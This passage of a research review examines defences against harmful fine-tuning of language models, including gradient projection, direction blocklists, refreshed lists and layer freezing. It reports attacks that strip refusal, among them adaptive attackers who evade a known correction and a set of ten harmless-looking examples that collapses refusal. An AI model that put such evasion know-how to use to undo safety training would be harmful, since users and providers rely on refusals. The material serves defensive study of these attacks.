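Some of the contrary evidence comes from gradients. *Safety at One Shot* decomposed the gradient of a single refusal example in four models. The 20 strongest directions accounted for 86% to 95% of its squared length. Editing a model along only those 20 directions restored its safety after harmful fine-tuning.

Ordinary training on one refusal example worked too. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 96.7% of harmful requests after training on database queries mixed with 100 harmful examples. Ten passes over the refusal example brought this to 0.0%, while the score on database queries fell from 97.3 to 97.1. Mistral and Qwen models also ended up slightly safer than before the harmful training, with almost no loss on the task.

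That is good evidence that a trainer can restore refusal without erasing a useful skill, but it doesn't show that a projection can pick the harmful part out of an update, because the repair adds a new update and leaves the old one in place. The choice of example also matters. Starting from a Llama-2-7B model that complied 95.2% of the time, three general refusals brought compliance down to at most 0.3%, but a refusal about malware left it at 16.4% and one about financial advice at 15.2%. This difference suggests that refusals don't all push the model in the same direction.

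*Safety at One Shot* found a high overlap between single refusals and a whole batch, above 0.8 in eleven of twelve comparisons and 0.75 in the other, but these figures need to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. The paper used essentially the same formula as Ponkshe and colleagues. The full set held 256 examples, and if each contributed 16 tokens, the batch gradient could span all 4,096 output directions of a matrix. If it did, every example, on any subject, would have an overlap of 1. It's hard to tell how much of the 0.8 reflects safety without knowing how many batch directions entered the calculation.

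Even if the safety signal is low-rank, it may be impossible to separate from learning the task. Rank counts the directions that safety uses, while separability depends on whether learning the task also requires those directions. For example, suppose the safety signal has rank 1, with the single direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. Blocking that direction removes nothing from a task gradient of (1, −1, 3), but it removes 8 of 11 units of squared length, or 73%, from a task gradient of (3, 1, 1).

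Measurements of this overlap in real training are mixed. *NeuronGuard* reports that the task and safety gradients point in conflicting directions in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. This alone is weak evidence of entanglement, since two random gradients would conflict about half the time. On clean data, Yi and colleagues found almost no conflict on average.

### Safety training that leaves other skills intact

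Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, give a different reason to expect separation. They used either LoRA or full fine-tuning to train three chat models to refuse 4,000 jailbreak prompts. The table shows the success rate of attacks from one jailbreak benchmark, followed by the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Before | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
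|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.05 / 70.43 | 0.05 / 67.22 | 7.80 / 69.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.30 / 54.48 | 0.05 / 9.34 | 0.45 / 53.49 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.70 / 56.81 | 0.00 / 6.25 | 7.15 / 53.36 |

Full fine-tuning almost eliminated successful attacks but badly damaged two of the models, which also often refused harmless requests. LoRA was slightly less safe but kept most of the models' general ability. In most layers, LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did, so a smaller update cannot explain the difference.

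Mou and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction of the weight updates. They compared the eight main input directions of each safety update with those of the original weights and took the largest cosine similarity between the two sets. In the matrices with the most similarity, this value was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. LoRA adapters for finance and programming were more similar to the original weights than the safety adapter was, and they reduced general performance more.

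The LoRA figure is close to what random directions would give. A model of this size has over 200 such matrices, and the largest cosine among that many random comparisons would be about 0.06. So LoRA safety training seems mostly to miss the main directions of the weights, as almost any direction would. The unusual result is that full fine-tuning overlaps with them so strongly.

The comparison is also with the original weights, not with the update that a later task would make. Two adapters could be at right angles to a model's main directions and still overlap heavily with each other. The result helps explain why safety training with LoRA does little damage to existing skills, but it does not show that a customer's later fine-tuning will preserve the model's refusal behavior.

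### Large weights and used weights

Zhou and Xie (2026), in *Fora*, argue that a skill need not rely on a weight matrix's largest singular directions, which limits what can be learned from comparing an update with them. The matrix combines everything the model has learned, so its largest directions show where the weights are large, while one skill may use directions of moderate strength. For example, a matrix might multiply the first entry of its input by 10 and the second by 1. If translation prompts produce inputs that are nonzero only in the second entry, protecting the strongest direction does nothing to protect translation.

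Zhou and Xie tested this with Qwen3-1.7B. They trained the model on one skill, then fully fine-tuned it on another while blocking updates along a list of input directions. They compared two lists, one with the 100 strongest input directions of each weight matrix and the other with the 16 main directions of the inputs that the first skill produced. Both setups also blocked the matrix's main output directions and were otherwise the same.

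Translation quality appears as perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts reference translations better. Maths is accuracy.

| New skill, protected skill | Before | No protection | Strongest weight directions | Directions the skill uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence parsing, translation | 4.35 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.39 |
| Maths, translation | 4.35 | 4.40 | 4.42 | 4.35 |
| Translation, maths | 49.70% | 47.43% | 47.05% | 48.84% |

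Protecting the strongest weight directions was slightly worse than no protection in every case. Protecting the shorter list of directions that the existing skill used prevented most or all of the loss in that skill. It only slightly reduced performance on the new skill, with parsing accuracy at 98.6% instead of 99.0%. When the model learned translation with maths protected, overlap with reference translations fell from 0.396 to 0.390, perhaps because the two skills share some input directions.

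The experiment used one small model and protected one skill at a time, never refusal. But the same argument applies to the alignment matrix, whose main directions show where training changed the weights most, not what refusal uses now. This is consistent with the tests by Ponkshe and colleagues, in which those directions failed, and it favours building lists from a layer's inputs.

Kim and colleagues cite the entanglement results as a reason to change coordinates before choosing what to freeze. In a preliminary test on a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, they averaged attack success over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak. The average was 53.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, 34.0% with the most safety-relevant tenth of the original weights frozen, and 18.4% with half of them frozen. Freezing a tenth of the coefficients in coordinates based on safety examples lowered it to 14.7%. With a tenth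 frozen, changing coordinates therefore lowered attack success by 19.3 points, versus 2.3 points in their main comparison. They don't report task accuracy alongside these figures, so the test doesn't show how each rule affected capability.

### Capability at equal safety

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should choose training settings by performance on a task with checkable answers, as a practitioner would, and only then compare safety. Otherwise the settings are arbitrary, and a defence can look effective because its settings limited how much the model learned.

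They applied this to Safe LoRA on four models and four tasks, testing two LoRA ranks, two choices of layers and up to five passes over the data. They selected the most accurate version of each method, ordinary LoRA and Safe LoRA, and also the Safe LoRA version with the fewest harmful answers. The table gives task accuracy, then the percentage of answers that Llama Guard classified as harmful on 1,840 safety questions.

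| Model and task | Original | LoRA | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 45.9 / 5.1 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 67.8 / 3.2 | 49.7 / 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 48.1 / 5.1 | 74.1 / 3.6 | 69.9 / 6.7 | 67.7 / 3.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, science | 26.1 / 9.4 | 55.4 / 10.8 | 47.4 / 8.3 | 46.3 / 6.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 57.7 / 27.0 | 72.8 / 8.5 | 79.1 / 6.9 | 78.1 / 6.6 |
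| Qwen3-8B, science | 23.7 / 6.8 | 77.7 / 5.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 |

In the first row, the safest version had 0.7 points fewer harmful answers than the most accurate one, but it kept only 17% of LoRA's gain on maths, while the most accurate version kept 97%. The task score matters because the version that barely learned the task would rank higher on safety alone.

On science questions, Llama-3.1-8B was 6.3 points less accurate with the safest version of Safe LoRA than with LoRA, although it gave almost the same share of harmful answers with both. With Safe LoRA, Qwen3-4B was more accurate and gave fewer harmful answers than with LoRA after maths training, but Qwen3-8B was less accurate and gave more harmful answers after science training.

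Across all 16 combinations of model and task, the most accurate Safe LoRA version was less accurate than LoRA in 11, tied in one and more accurate in four. Harmful answers became rarer in 11 and more common in five. Some of the largest safety gains came from multiple-choice training, where Llama Guard's verdicts are unreliable. Vishnubhotla and colleagues did not select the safest version of ordinary LoRA. Doing so would have made the comparison fairer, because stopping training at a different point might also have improved safety.

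In the mixed-data experiments by Ponkshe and colleagues, with a quarter of the directions allowed, Llama-3.2-1B had a harmfulness score of 2.90 whether those were the strongest alignment directions or random ones. It solved 20% of maths problems with the alignment directions and 16% with the random ones, which is the best result for an alignment allowlist in their study. The random directions did better on Qwen-2.5-7B, which solved 75% of problems with either list but had a harmfulness score of 1.40 with the random directions and 1.55 with the alignment directions. Llama-2-7B had the same scores with both lists.

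Discarding a random half of the directions also affected the models differently. Llama-2-7B kept half of its maths gain and 31% of its added harmfulness, which is a fairly good trade-off. Qwen-2.5-7B kept only 14% of its maths gain and 27% of its added harmfulness. The maths gain and the added harmfulness therefore don't shrink in a fixed proportion, even when the discarded directions are chosen at random.

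Constraints also need to be compared with repairing the model after training. In *Safety at One Shot*, ordinary fine-tuning on harmless database queries raised Llama-2-7B's attack success rate from 0.0% to 15.4%. Training on one refusal afterwards returned it to 0.0%, kept the task score at 99.4 and took about a minute of computing time. The most effective other method also reached 0.0%, with a task score of 99.0, but added almost two and a half hours. The paper did not test Safe LoRA, so its loss of accuracy relative to this repair remains unmeasured.

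## When the listed directions go out of date during training

GuardSpace (Zhang and colleagues) and CWAC (*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*) compute their lists once, on the original model, and apply them to every update. Such fixed lists can go out of date during training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer and colleagues, February 2026) argues that projection with a fixed list protects the model only at the start of training, because the curvature of the task loss later bends training back into the directions that safety depends on. However, the paper's theorem describes a different problem, which projection does solve.

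### Why the damage accelerates

Springer and colleagues measure safety by the log-probability that the model assigns to ideal safe answers, and define the safety loss as the drop in this log-probability during fine-tuning. They assume that the original model is already optimal, so a small weight change Δθ produces a safety loss of about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ. F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how much the model's output probabilities change when the weights move in each direction. The directions that change them most span the sensitive subspace.

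The theorem has three conditions, which together form the Alignment Instability Condition:

- **Low-rank sensitivity:** F is at least λ along a few directions and close to zero along the rest.
- **Initial orthogonality:** the first task gradient g has almost no component in the sensitive subspace.
- **Curvature coupling:** the gradient turns toward that subspace as the weights move. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss, the part of Hg inside the subspace, weighted by the square root of F, has length at least γ.

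For plain gradient descent with very small steps, let t be the learning rate times the number of steps. The weights then move by −tg + (t²/2)Hg, plus smaller terms, where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights. The first term lies outside the sensitive subspace, so movement inside it comes from the second term and grows as t². Safety loss grows with the square of that movement, so it grows as t⁴.

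Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, that both start at zero. Its task loss is −x − cxy and its safety loss is λy²/2. At the start, the task gradient is (−1, 0), so training raises x and leaves y unchanged. But the slope along y is −cx, so training starts to raise y as x grows. After training for time t, x is about t and y is rising at a rate of about ct. That gives y ≈ ct²/2 and a safety loss of about λc²t⁴/8. For λ = 100 and c = 0.5, the safety loss is about 0.005 at t = 0.2 and 0.08 at t = 0.4. Doubling the training time multiplies the safety loss by about 16, so an early safety check would show very little of the later damage.

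In this example γ = c√λ, so the damage equals γ²t⁴/8. Springer and colleagues state the growth as λγ²t⁴, which counts λ twice, since γ already includes it. Their proof ends with the correct γ²t⁴.

### Blocking the sensitive weight stops this drift

The theorem concerns unconstrained training. If a blocklist removes the y component of every step, y stays at zero however large the later gradients along y are. The same holds for any fixed list, because each permitted step is orthogonal to every listed direction, and so is the sum of the steps. The curvature of the task loss therefore cannot move the weights along a listed direction, provided the projection applies to the actual step and not just to the gradient that Adam receives.

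The theorem does apply to a weaker precaution, checking that the first gradient looks harmless and then training freely. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that this reduces the damage to safety but leaves most of it. Llama-3.1-8B was fully fine-tuned on the 100 Alpaca examples whose initial gradients least resembled those of harmful data. Attack success rose from 6.2% to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples.

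### When the sensitive direction itself moves

A fixed list fails if safety comes to depend on different directions as the weights change. Suppose the safety loss is λ(y + kx²/2)²/2. Its slope and curvature at the starting point are the same as in the previous example, and both are zero along x, so any list built from gradients or from F would contain only y. Blocking y keeps it at zero while training moves along x, and the safety loss grows to λk²x⁴/8. With λ = 100 and k = 0.5, the loss reaches 0.08 at x = 0.4, the same as in the unconstrained run in the first example.

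An allowlist containing only x fails in the same way, because with two weights it is the same rule as the blocklist. Trusted directions taken from a short clean run, as in TDGA, also have this weakness, because they are known to be harmless only over the distance that run covered.

Recomputing the list during training addresses this problem. Safety here depends on y + kx²/2, which changes fastest along (kx, 1). That direction is (0, 1) at the start and (0.2, 1) at x = 0.4. A list recomputed at x = 0.4 would block (0.2, 1) and permit (1, −0.2), so y would fall slightly as x rose. With continuous recomputation, y would stay equal to −kx²/2 and the safety loss would stay at zero. Periodic recomputation reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. Splitting the run into n equal stretches, each with a fresh list, divides the final loss by n². One refresh halfway therefore cuts the loss from 0.08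 to 0.02, and three evenly spaced refreshes cut it to 0.005.

In an appendix, Springer and colleagues consider a rotating sensitive subspace and keep the t⁴ law by requiring the coupling to be stronger than the rotation. Without that requirement, the law can fail. In an unconstrained run, y + kx²/2 grows as (c + k)t²/2, so if k = −c the two effects cancel and almost no damage occurs, even though all three conditions hold. The main proof misses this case because it allows an error proportional to t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. They call damage under these conditions "structurally inevitable", but it is only possible.

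GuardSpace's list is less prone to going out of date than a list of gradients, because an exact projector also preserves the input vectors from which the list was built. The list can still go out of date for prompts outside the sample.

### What experiments say about the drift

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Gemini-2.5-Flash then scored the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

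| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B: full / LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B: full / LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 / 2.07 | 1.77 / 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 / 2.68 | 1.76 / 1.31 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.42 / 3.63 | 1.38 / 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen to break safety | 3.68 / 3.15 | 3.70 / 1.18 |
| 100 examples of risky financial advice | 3.78 / 3.94 | 3.82 / 4.71 |
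| 100 examples of bad medical advice | 3.86 / 3.92 | 3.65 / 2.46 |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 3.98 / 4.55 | 4.51 / 4.89 |

For each run they also computed an overlap score, vᵀFv, where v is the weight change compressed to 4,096 numbers by a random projection. They estimated F from 100 safe answers. Under full fine-tuning, the financial and medical advice scored about as high as the openly harmful data, while the summaries, maths problems and random Alpaca examples scored much lower. The Alpaca examples chosen to break safety did a lot of damage, but their overlap scores did not clearly stand out.

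Under LoRA, the score did not clearly track harm. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, which makes the original F a poor guide. If so, the list of directions went out of date during training.

Even the full fine-tuning result gives the theory only modest support. The overlap score grows with the square of the update's length, so it may partly measure how far the weights moved, and the experiment had no norm-matched control. The score also seems to have missed the maths problems, which made Qwen3-1.7B nearly as harmful as the bad medical advice did. Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk before deployment, but a developer can compute it only after training the model, because it depends on the finished weight change.

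More importantly, the experiments did not measure γ, which would have taken too much computation, or track how the drift and the damage grew over time. They also did not include a projection defence.

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B while fine-tuning it on 5,000 examples from Dolly. They measured movement along the direction in which harmful fine-tuning had moved the same model. That movement was fastest at the start and then slowed, whereas growth with t² would start slowly and speed up. Yet a reward model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during the fast phase, and later fell below 1. Apparently the weights could move some distance before refusal collapsed, which fits the idea of a safe region around the original weights better than the t⁴ law. The comparison is indirect, however, because a direction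 learned from harmful data need not lie in the sensitive subspace.

There is better evidence that sensitivity changes during training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples multiplied the largest Fisher eigenvalue for safety by 11.2 in the output matrix of the last layer's MLP module, while the eigenvalues in middle layers fell. The same eigenvalue for science questions grew by a factor of only 1.2. A defence that protects the layers that mattered most at the start could therefore protect the wrong ones. But the measurement uses gradients on fixed refusal texts, which usually grow when the model becomes less likely to refuse, so weaker refusal may itself have caused part of the rise. The eigenvalues also measure only how strong the sensitivity is along a direction, so they can't show whether the direction itself changed.

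Two studies tracked refusal directions during training, but in models' internal vectors rather than their weights. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) re-estimated the direction at checkpoints while training three models on a mix of reasoning and dialogue data. The direction drifted in all three, most in the early stages. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, tracked a subspace of several directions and found that it moved steadily away from the original during training on just 10 harmful examples.

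### Refreshing the list

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* tests refreshing directly, with the roles reversed. Its method, Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA), protects general ability while a model undergoes safety training:

1. Every K steps, compute the loss gradient at the current weights on a small batch from each of two reference sets. One contains 200 examples of helpful answers and the other 200 examples of truthful ones.
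2. Make the gradients orthonormal with the Gram-Schmidt procedure, dropping any that nearly duplicates an earlier one. The result is the list U.
3. At every step, compute the safety gradient g, replace it with g − UUᵀg, and update the weights.

Like Orthogonal Gradient Descent, this method protects the reference losses only to first order, but its list is never more than K steps old. The paper sets K to 30 for supervised fine-tuning on refusals and to 5 for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. At the reported batch size, a supervised run uses about 8 lists and a DPO run uses about 16.

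The table shows the effect of K on Qwen2.5-7B. Each cell gives scores out of 100 for jailbreak resistance, accuracy on SimpleQA (a test of short factual questions), and accuracy at following instructions, in that order.

| List | DPO | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.8 / 3.3 / 64.3 | 44.8 / 3.3 / 64.3 |
| No projection | 63.6 / 1.6 / 63.2 | 90.5 / 0.8 / 57.3 |
| Computed once | 65.1 / 1.5 / 60.8 | 89.0 / 1.0 / 58.0 |
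| Every 10 steps (DPO) or 30 | 65.0 / 2.9 / 61.9 | 87.4 / 3.6 / 63.0 |
| Every 5 steps (DPO) or 15 | 72.6 / 3.4 / 63.4 | 87.7 / 3.6 / 64.1 |
| Every 2 steps (DPO) or 5 | 80.6 / 3.5 / 59.9 | 89.8 / 3.7 / 61.9 |

A list computed once recovered almost none of the factual accuracy lost during safety training, while every refreshed list recovered most or all of it. Instruction-following was best at intermediate refresh frequencies. Models trained with the list computed once scored slightly higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, than those trained with refreshed lists.

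These results are the most direct evidence that a fixed list goes out of date. However, each refresh also draws new reference examples, so refreshed lists cover more of the data over a whole run, which could explain some of the gain. A control that draws new batches but always computes their gradients at the original weights would show how much of the gain comes from updating the list as the weights change.

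The paper's headline figure can also mislead, because it averages relative changes on ten benchmarks and a benchmark with a tiny starting score can dominate the average. When supervised fine-tuning was followed by DPO, OGPSA raised the average gain over the original model from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama-3.1-8B. On Llama, SimpleQA accuracy was 0.28% without OGPSA and 3.28% with it, and this alone accounts for more than the entire improvement in the average. OGPSA did raise Llama's instruction-following from 43.3% to 57.7%, but it also made the model less safe, lowering its refusal rate on toxic requests from 59.4% to 45.8%.

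OGPSA adds moderate overhead. Supervised fine-tuning took 1 hour 49 minutes without it and 2 hours 56 minutes with it, compared with 4 hours 5 minutes when the trainer mixed in 10,000 general examples. OGPSA processed only 11% more text than plain fine-tuning, so most of the added time must come from handling gradients as large as the model.

To protect refusal, a developer could swap the two kinds of data by computing the list from safety examples and projecting the customer's gradients. SafeGrad already does something similar with one direction, which it recomputes at every step.

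### How a refreshed list can absorb damage

Refreshing the list can preserve damage done before the refresh, a risk that a fixed list does not have. In the example with the moving direction, suppose the engineer blocks y until x reaches 0.4 and then refreshes the list. By that point y + kx²/2 has risen from 0 to 0.04. The new list blocks the direction that would change this value, so the value stays near 0.04 and the safety loss of 0.08 remains. The new list would even remove any part of a task step that happened to repair the damage.

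SafeAnchor, from Guo and colleagues, adapts a model to medicine, law and programming in turn, so its safety directions can go out of date. After each domain, it recomputes the directions on the adapted model, using 500 fixed examples of refusals and helpful answers. It then merges them with the old ones and keeps enough directions to cover 90% of the variance. During training it also penalises changes in the model's predictions on safety examples, but it measures these changes against the model from just before the current domain, so the baseline for law includes any small loss of safety from training on medicine.

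To catch losses that build up this way, SafeAnchor compares the refusal rate after each domain with that of the original model. If the rate has fallen by more than 5%, the method trains on safety examples for 200 steps. This happened three times in 15 adaptations. On Llama-2-7B, the combined score for refusal, truthfulness and lack of bias fell from 91.4 before the three domains to 85.2 after them with SafeAnchor, 67.4 with SafeGrad and 43.6 with ordinary LoRA. SafeAnchor combines a refreshed list with a penalty and repair training, so these results do not show how much refreshing contributes.

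Merging lists also involves a trade-off. In the two-weight example, keeping both the old direction (0, 1) and the new one (0.2, 1) would block the whole plane and stop all learning. A 90% threshold would keep only their average, roughly (0.1, 1), which is already out of date at x = 0.4.

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) keep the reference fixed instead. They work with guard models, which screen requests for other AI systems, and penalise changes in the model's internal vectors along a safety subspace. Both the subspace and the reference vectors come from the original model, so the penalty still counts changes from earlier in training. After fine-tuning on 2,000 Alpaca examples, the refusal rate of one guard model, Granite Guardian, fell from 85% to 0%. With the penalty, it fell only to 75%, though the test had only 20 harmful prompts.

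The method updates only the weight given to each direction, every 50 steps. That weight depends on how far the current model's vectors extend along the direction. If fine-tuning weakens a safety signal, the weight on its direction can fall, and the penalty then does less to restore the signal. Re-estimating a refusal direction has a similar problem, because a model that has mostly stopped refusing may no longer have a clear one.

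A safer design, used in SafeGrad, recomputes the directions at the current weights but measures harm against a frozen copy of the original model. In the example, the gradient of the original safety loss at x = 0.4 points along (0.2, 1). SafeGrad adds this gradient to each step, which would move y + kx²/2 back toward zero, whereas a refreshed projection alone would hold it at 0.04.

Refreshing an allowlist is riskier still if the new directions come from the run itself. Once a model has begun to exploit a loophole, its recent updates contain the directions used to exploit it, and a refresh would add them to the trusted list. To avoid this, the trainer would have to repeat the short clean run from the current weights, on data known to be free of the loophole. Even then, the new directions would come from clean training of a model that had already partly learned to exploit the loophole.

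## Accidental contamination and deliberate evasion

A blocklist or allowlist that protects against harmful data included in a customer's file by mistake can still fail against someone deliberately trying to evade it. The experiments on SafeGrad, GuardSpace and AsFT varied the share of harmful data but did not adapt the training to the defence. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues ran the main test that includes such adaptation.

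### Freezing the layers where refusal was found

Their first defence is a blocklist of whole layers. To choose the layers, they ran the original model alongside a copy that had lost its refusal after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. They then overwrote the copy's internal vectors with the original's, one layer at a time. Doing this in an early layer changed nothing, but from a certain depth onwards it restored refusal almost completely. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, that depth was around layer 15 to 17. This suggested that freezing every layer up to that depth would protect refusal.

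Lee and colleagues froze those layers, 18 of the 32 in Llama, and repeated the attack on the rest. The attacker knew which layers were frozen. Before the attack, each of the six models explicitly refused at least 91 of 100 harmful requests. Even with the layers frozen, none refused more than 4 after the attack.

Full fine-tuning gave the same result as LoRA on Llama. Freezing the layers listed by SPPFT, an earlier layer-freezing method, also gave the same result on the four models for which its developers had published a list. Refusal rates on those models ended between 0% and 19%, and freezing the same number of layers elsewhere in the model worked about as well. SPPFT's original tests used backdoored or ordinary instruction data, so its good results there do not contradict these results.

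Refusal counts slightly understate the freeze's benefit because they miss answers that were neither recognisable refusals nor unsafe. Across the six models, the share of such answers rose from 7% to 30% with the freeze, and two thirds of these contained a legal or ethical warning. Llama Guard rated 89% to 95% of OLMo-2-13B's answers unsafe after the unrestricted attack and 23% to 63% with the freeze. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, the unsafe share fell only from about 96% to about 90%.

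When Lee and colleagues repeated the overwriting test on the frozen and attacked Llama model, the damage had moved to later layers, and refusal came back only at layer 27 or 28. Freezing up to layer 23 pushed this to layer 29 or 30. In the other five models, refusal came back two to nine layers above the frozen part. As they froze more of Llama, the whole update shrank to 55% of its unrestricted length, while the average change in each matrix that could still train grew to 157% of its unrestricted size.

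The overwriting test correctly showed that the upper layers would still refuse if they received healthy vectors from below, but it didn't rule out that further training could teach those layers to ignore such vectors.

Blocking updates to more layers helps some models. When only the last layer could be trained, OLMo-2-13B still refused at least 90% of harmful requests after the attack, and OLMo-2-7B refused about 70%. The other four models refused at most 13%, although Llama Guard rated almost none of Qwen2.5-14B's answers unsafe. Freezing this many layers would also limit honest customers to training a single layer.

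### When only a few examples are harmful

The same freeze works much better when a small amount of harmful data gets into the training set by accident. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples, most of them ordinary instructions, and varied how many were harmful. The table shows the refusal rate over three runs. The original model's refusal rate was 92% to 96%.

| Harmful examples out of 100 | No freeze | Layers 0–17 frozen | Top 18 layers frozen |
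|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
| 15 | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
| 35 | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% |

With five harmful examples, the choice of layers clearly mattered, since freezing the same number of layers at the top did almost nothing. The model also learned most of its task, with its loss on unseen answers falling from 1.94 to about 1.54, compared with about 1.49 without the freeze. With 15 harmful examples, the protection had nearly disappeared, so it would do little against an attacker, who can choose how many to include.

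Every run in the first row had 100 examples, so the number of harmful examples rose with their share. The row therefore does not show that contamination up to 5% is safe in a larger dataset. When the data was entirely harmful, the freeze held on Llama at ten examples but had collapsed by 25, so the number of harmful examples may matter more than their share. If a customer uploads 5,000 examples with 5% contamination, 250 of them are harmful.

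Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested SaLoRA, a null-space blocklist, on that mixture. After training, Llama-3.2-3B refused 16% of harmful requests and Qwen3-4B refused 12%, compared with 4% and 6% with plain LoRA. After training on clean data, both models refused 99% with SaLoRA. The clean-data result is weak evidence for SaLoRA because the models refused 95% and 99% with plain LoRA, so there was hardly any damage to prevent.

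SaLoRA and layer freezing are different methods, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the number of examples. SafeGrad held up against 250 examples in a dataset of 1,000, so not every blocklist fails at that number. But a provider should test any of these methods at the dataset sizes its customers use, and report the point at which protection fails.

The provider also can't reliably infer the customer's intentions from the file. Li and colleagues reproduced an attack in which the customer uploads ten harmless question-and-answer pairs on everyday subjects. The refusal rate fell from 74% to 6% in Llama-3.2-3B and from 100% to 22% in Qwen3-4B. A filter for harmful content would catch many cases of accidental contamination but miss this attack. A constraint on the update applies whatever the examples contain, which is an argument for using one, though Li and colleagues didn't test a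 constraint against this attack.

### Removing an update's largest directions

Sometimes the defender receives an adapter that someone else has already trained. For this case, Lee and colleagues tried decomposing the update to each matrix and deleting its two largest directions. This method derives its blocklist from the update itself, assuming that the harmful change is also the largest one. It needs the original model but no safety data.

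In one training set-up, which used three passes over harmful data with LoRA on the attention matrices, deleting the two largest directions of the update restored refusal rates to between 76% and 100% on four models. Deleting two random directions never raised the rate above 26%. However, two random directions usually contain much less of the update than the two largest, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of which directions are deleted from the effect of how much of the update is deleted.

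Ordinary changes to the training settings weakened the correction on Llama-3.1-8B. Refusal returned to 99% of its normal rate in the original set-up, but to only 74% when LoRA adapted all seven kinds of matrix, and to 35% when training also ran for eight passes instead of three. An honest customer might choose either setting. The two largest directions accounted for more of the update in longer runs, about 60% of its squared length after eight passes compared with 50% after one. But the update had grown so much that the part left behind was about three times as long.

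The next two attackers, A and B, knew that the defender would delete the two largest directions and trained with that in mind. The correction failed against A. The corrected model refused nothing, and Llama Guard rated 94% to 98% of its answers unsafe. B removed refusal in only two of three runs, and in those two the correction restored the refusal rate to between 72% and 94%.

To predict when the correction would fail, Lee and colleagues built a detector from the shapes of 75 harmless updates and set it to raise few false alarms. It caught all three runs by A, which had evaded the correction with updates unlike any in the harmless set. But the correction had failed in 14 runs altogether, and the detector missed the other 11. Ten of those were ordinary attacks that made no attempt at evasion, and their updates looked like normal fine-tuning.

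How much an honest customer loses from the correction depends on the measure. On mixed data, Lee and colleagues deleted the fewest directions that would restore refusal. On average, the model then kept 98% of its improvement in predicting reference answers, but only 28% of its improvement in word overlap when it wrote its own answers.

### Does the direction matter, or only the size?

The studies of Safe LoRA, AsFT, CSULoRA and TDGA all lacked a norm-matched control. Lee and colleagues ran one for a Safe LoRA-style projection, matching norms matrix by matrix.

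The table gives refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B. All the training data was harmful. One ordinary attack uses LoRA on all seven kinds of matrix for five passes over the data, and the other uses it on the attention matrices for three passes. Attackers A and B are the same as before.

| Correction | Length left | Ordinary, all matrices | Ordinary, attention only | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2–6% |
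| Project matrices below a threshold of 0.5 | 28–79% | 0–4% | 0% | 2–6% | 82–92% |
| Project every matrix | 8–17% | 88–96% | 80–94% | 94–98% | 92–94% |
| Shrink to the same length | 8–17% | 48–78% | 28–70% | 94–98% | 92–94% |
| Project onto a random subspace | 42–46% | 2–36% | 2–22% | 44–78% | 94–96% |

Full projection worked better than shrinking against the ordinary attacks in every run. Both methods left updates of equal length, so the difference must come from the updates' direction. Shrinking alone still restored a good part of the refusal, so any study without this control will overstate the effect of its list.

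Against A and B, shrinking did as well as projection. Lee and colleagues treat this as evidence against projection, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because both corrections restored refusal to about the original model's level and so neither had much room to do better. The informed attackers' updates were also short, averaging about 0.23 per matrix compared with 0.61 for the ordinary attack on all matrices, so cutting A's update to 8% of its length leaves very little of it.

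A and B did not know about the projection either, so no one in this experiment tried to evade it. A and B had prepared for the deletion of the two largest directions, so their columns show how well projection works against attacks aimed at another defence.

The control also doesn't show that safety training supplies the right directions. A shrunken update keeps whatever harmful direction it had, while almost any projection would remove much of it. The random subspace was meant to test this, but it kept several times as much of the update as the alignment directions did and could have done worse for that reason alone. The experiment didn't include a random projection shrunk to the same length as the alignment projection. Ponkshe and colleagues did compare lists that kept similar amounts of the update, and the strongest alignment directions preserved more harm than random ones. The two studies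 support changing an update's direction but give no good reason to think the alignment matrix is the best basis for choosing the new one.

Full projection, which gave the best result in the table, discarded 83% to 92% of the update's length. Lee and colleagues could not measure how much performance on a useful task would remain, because their training data contained nothing useful. Safe LoRA normally projects fewer matrices, but at its default threshold of 0.5 the projection restored almost none of the model's refusals under either ordinary attack.

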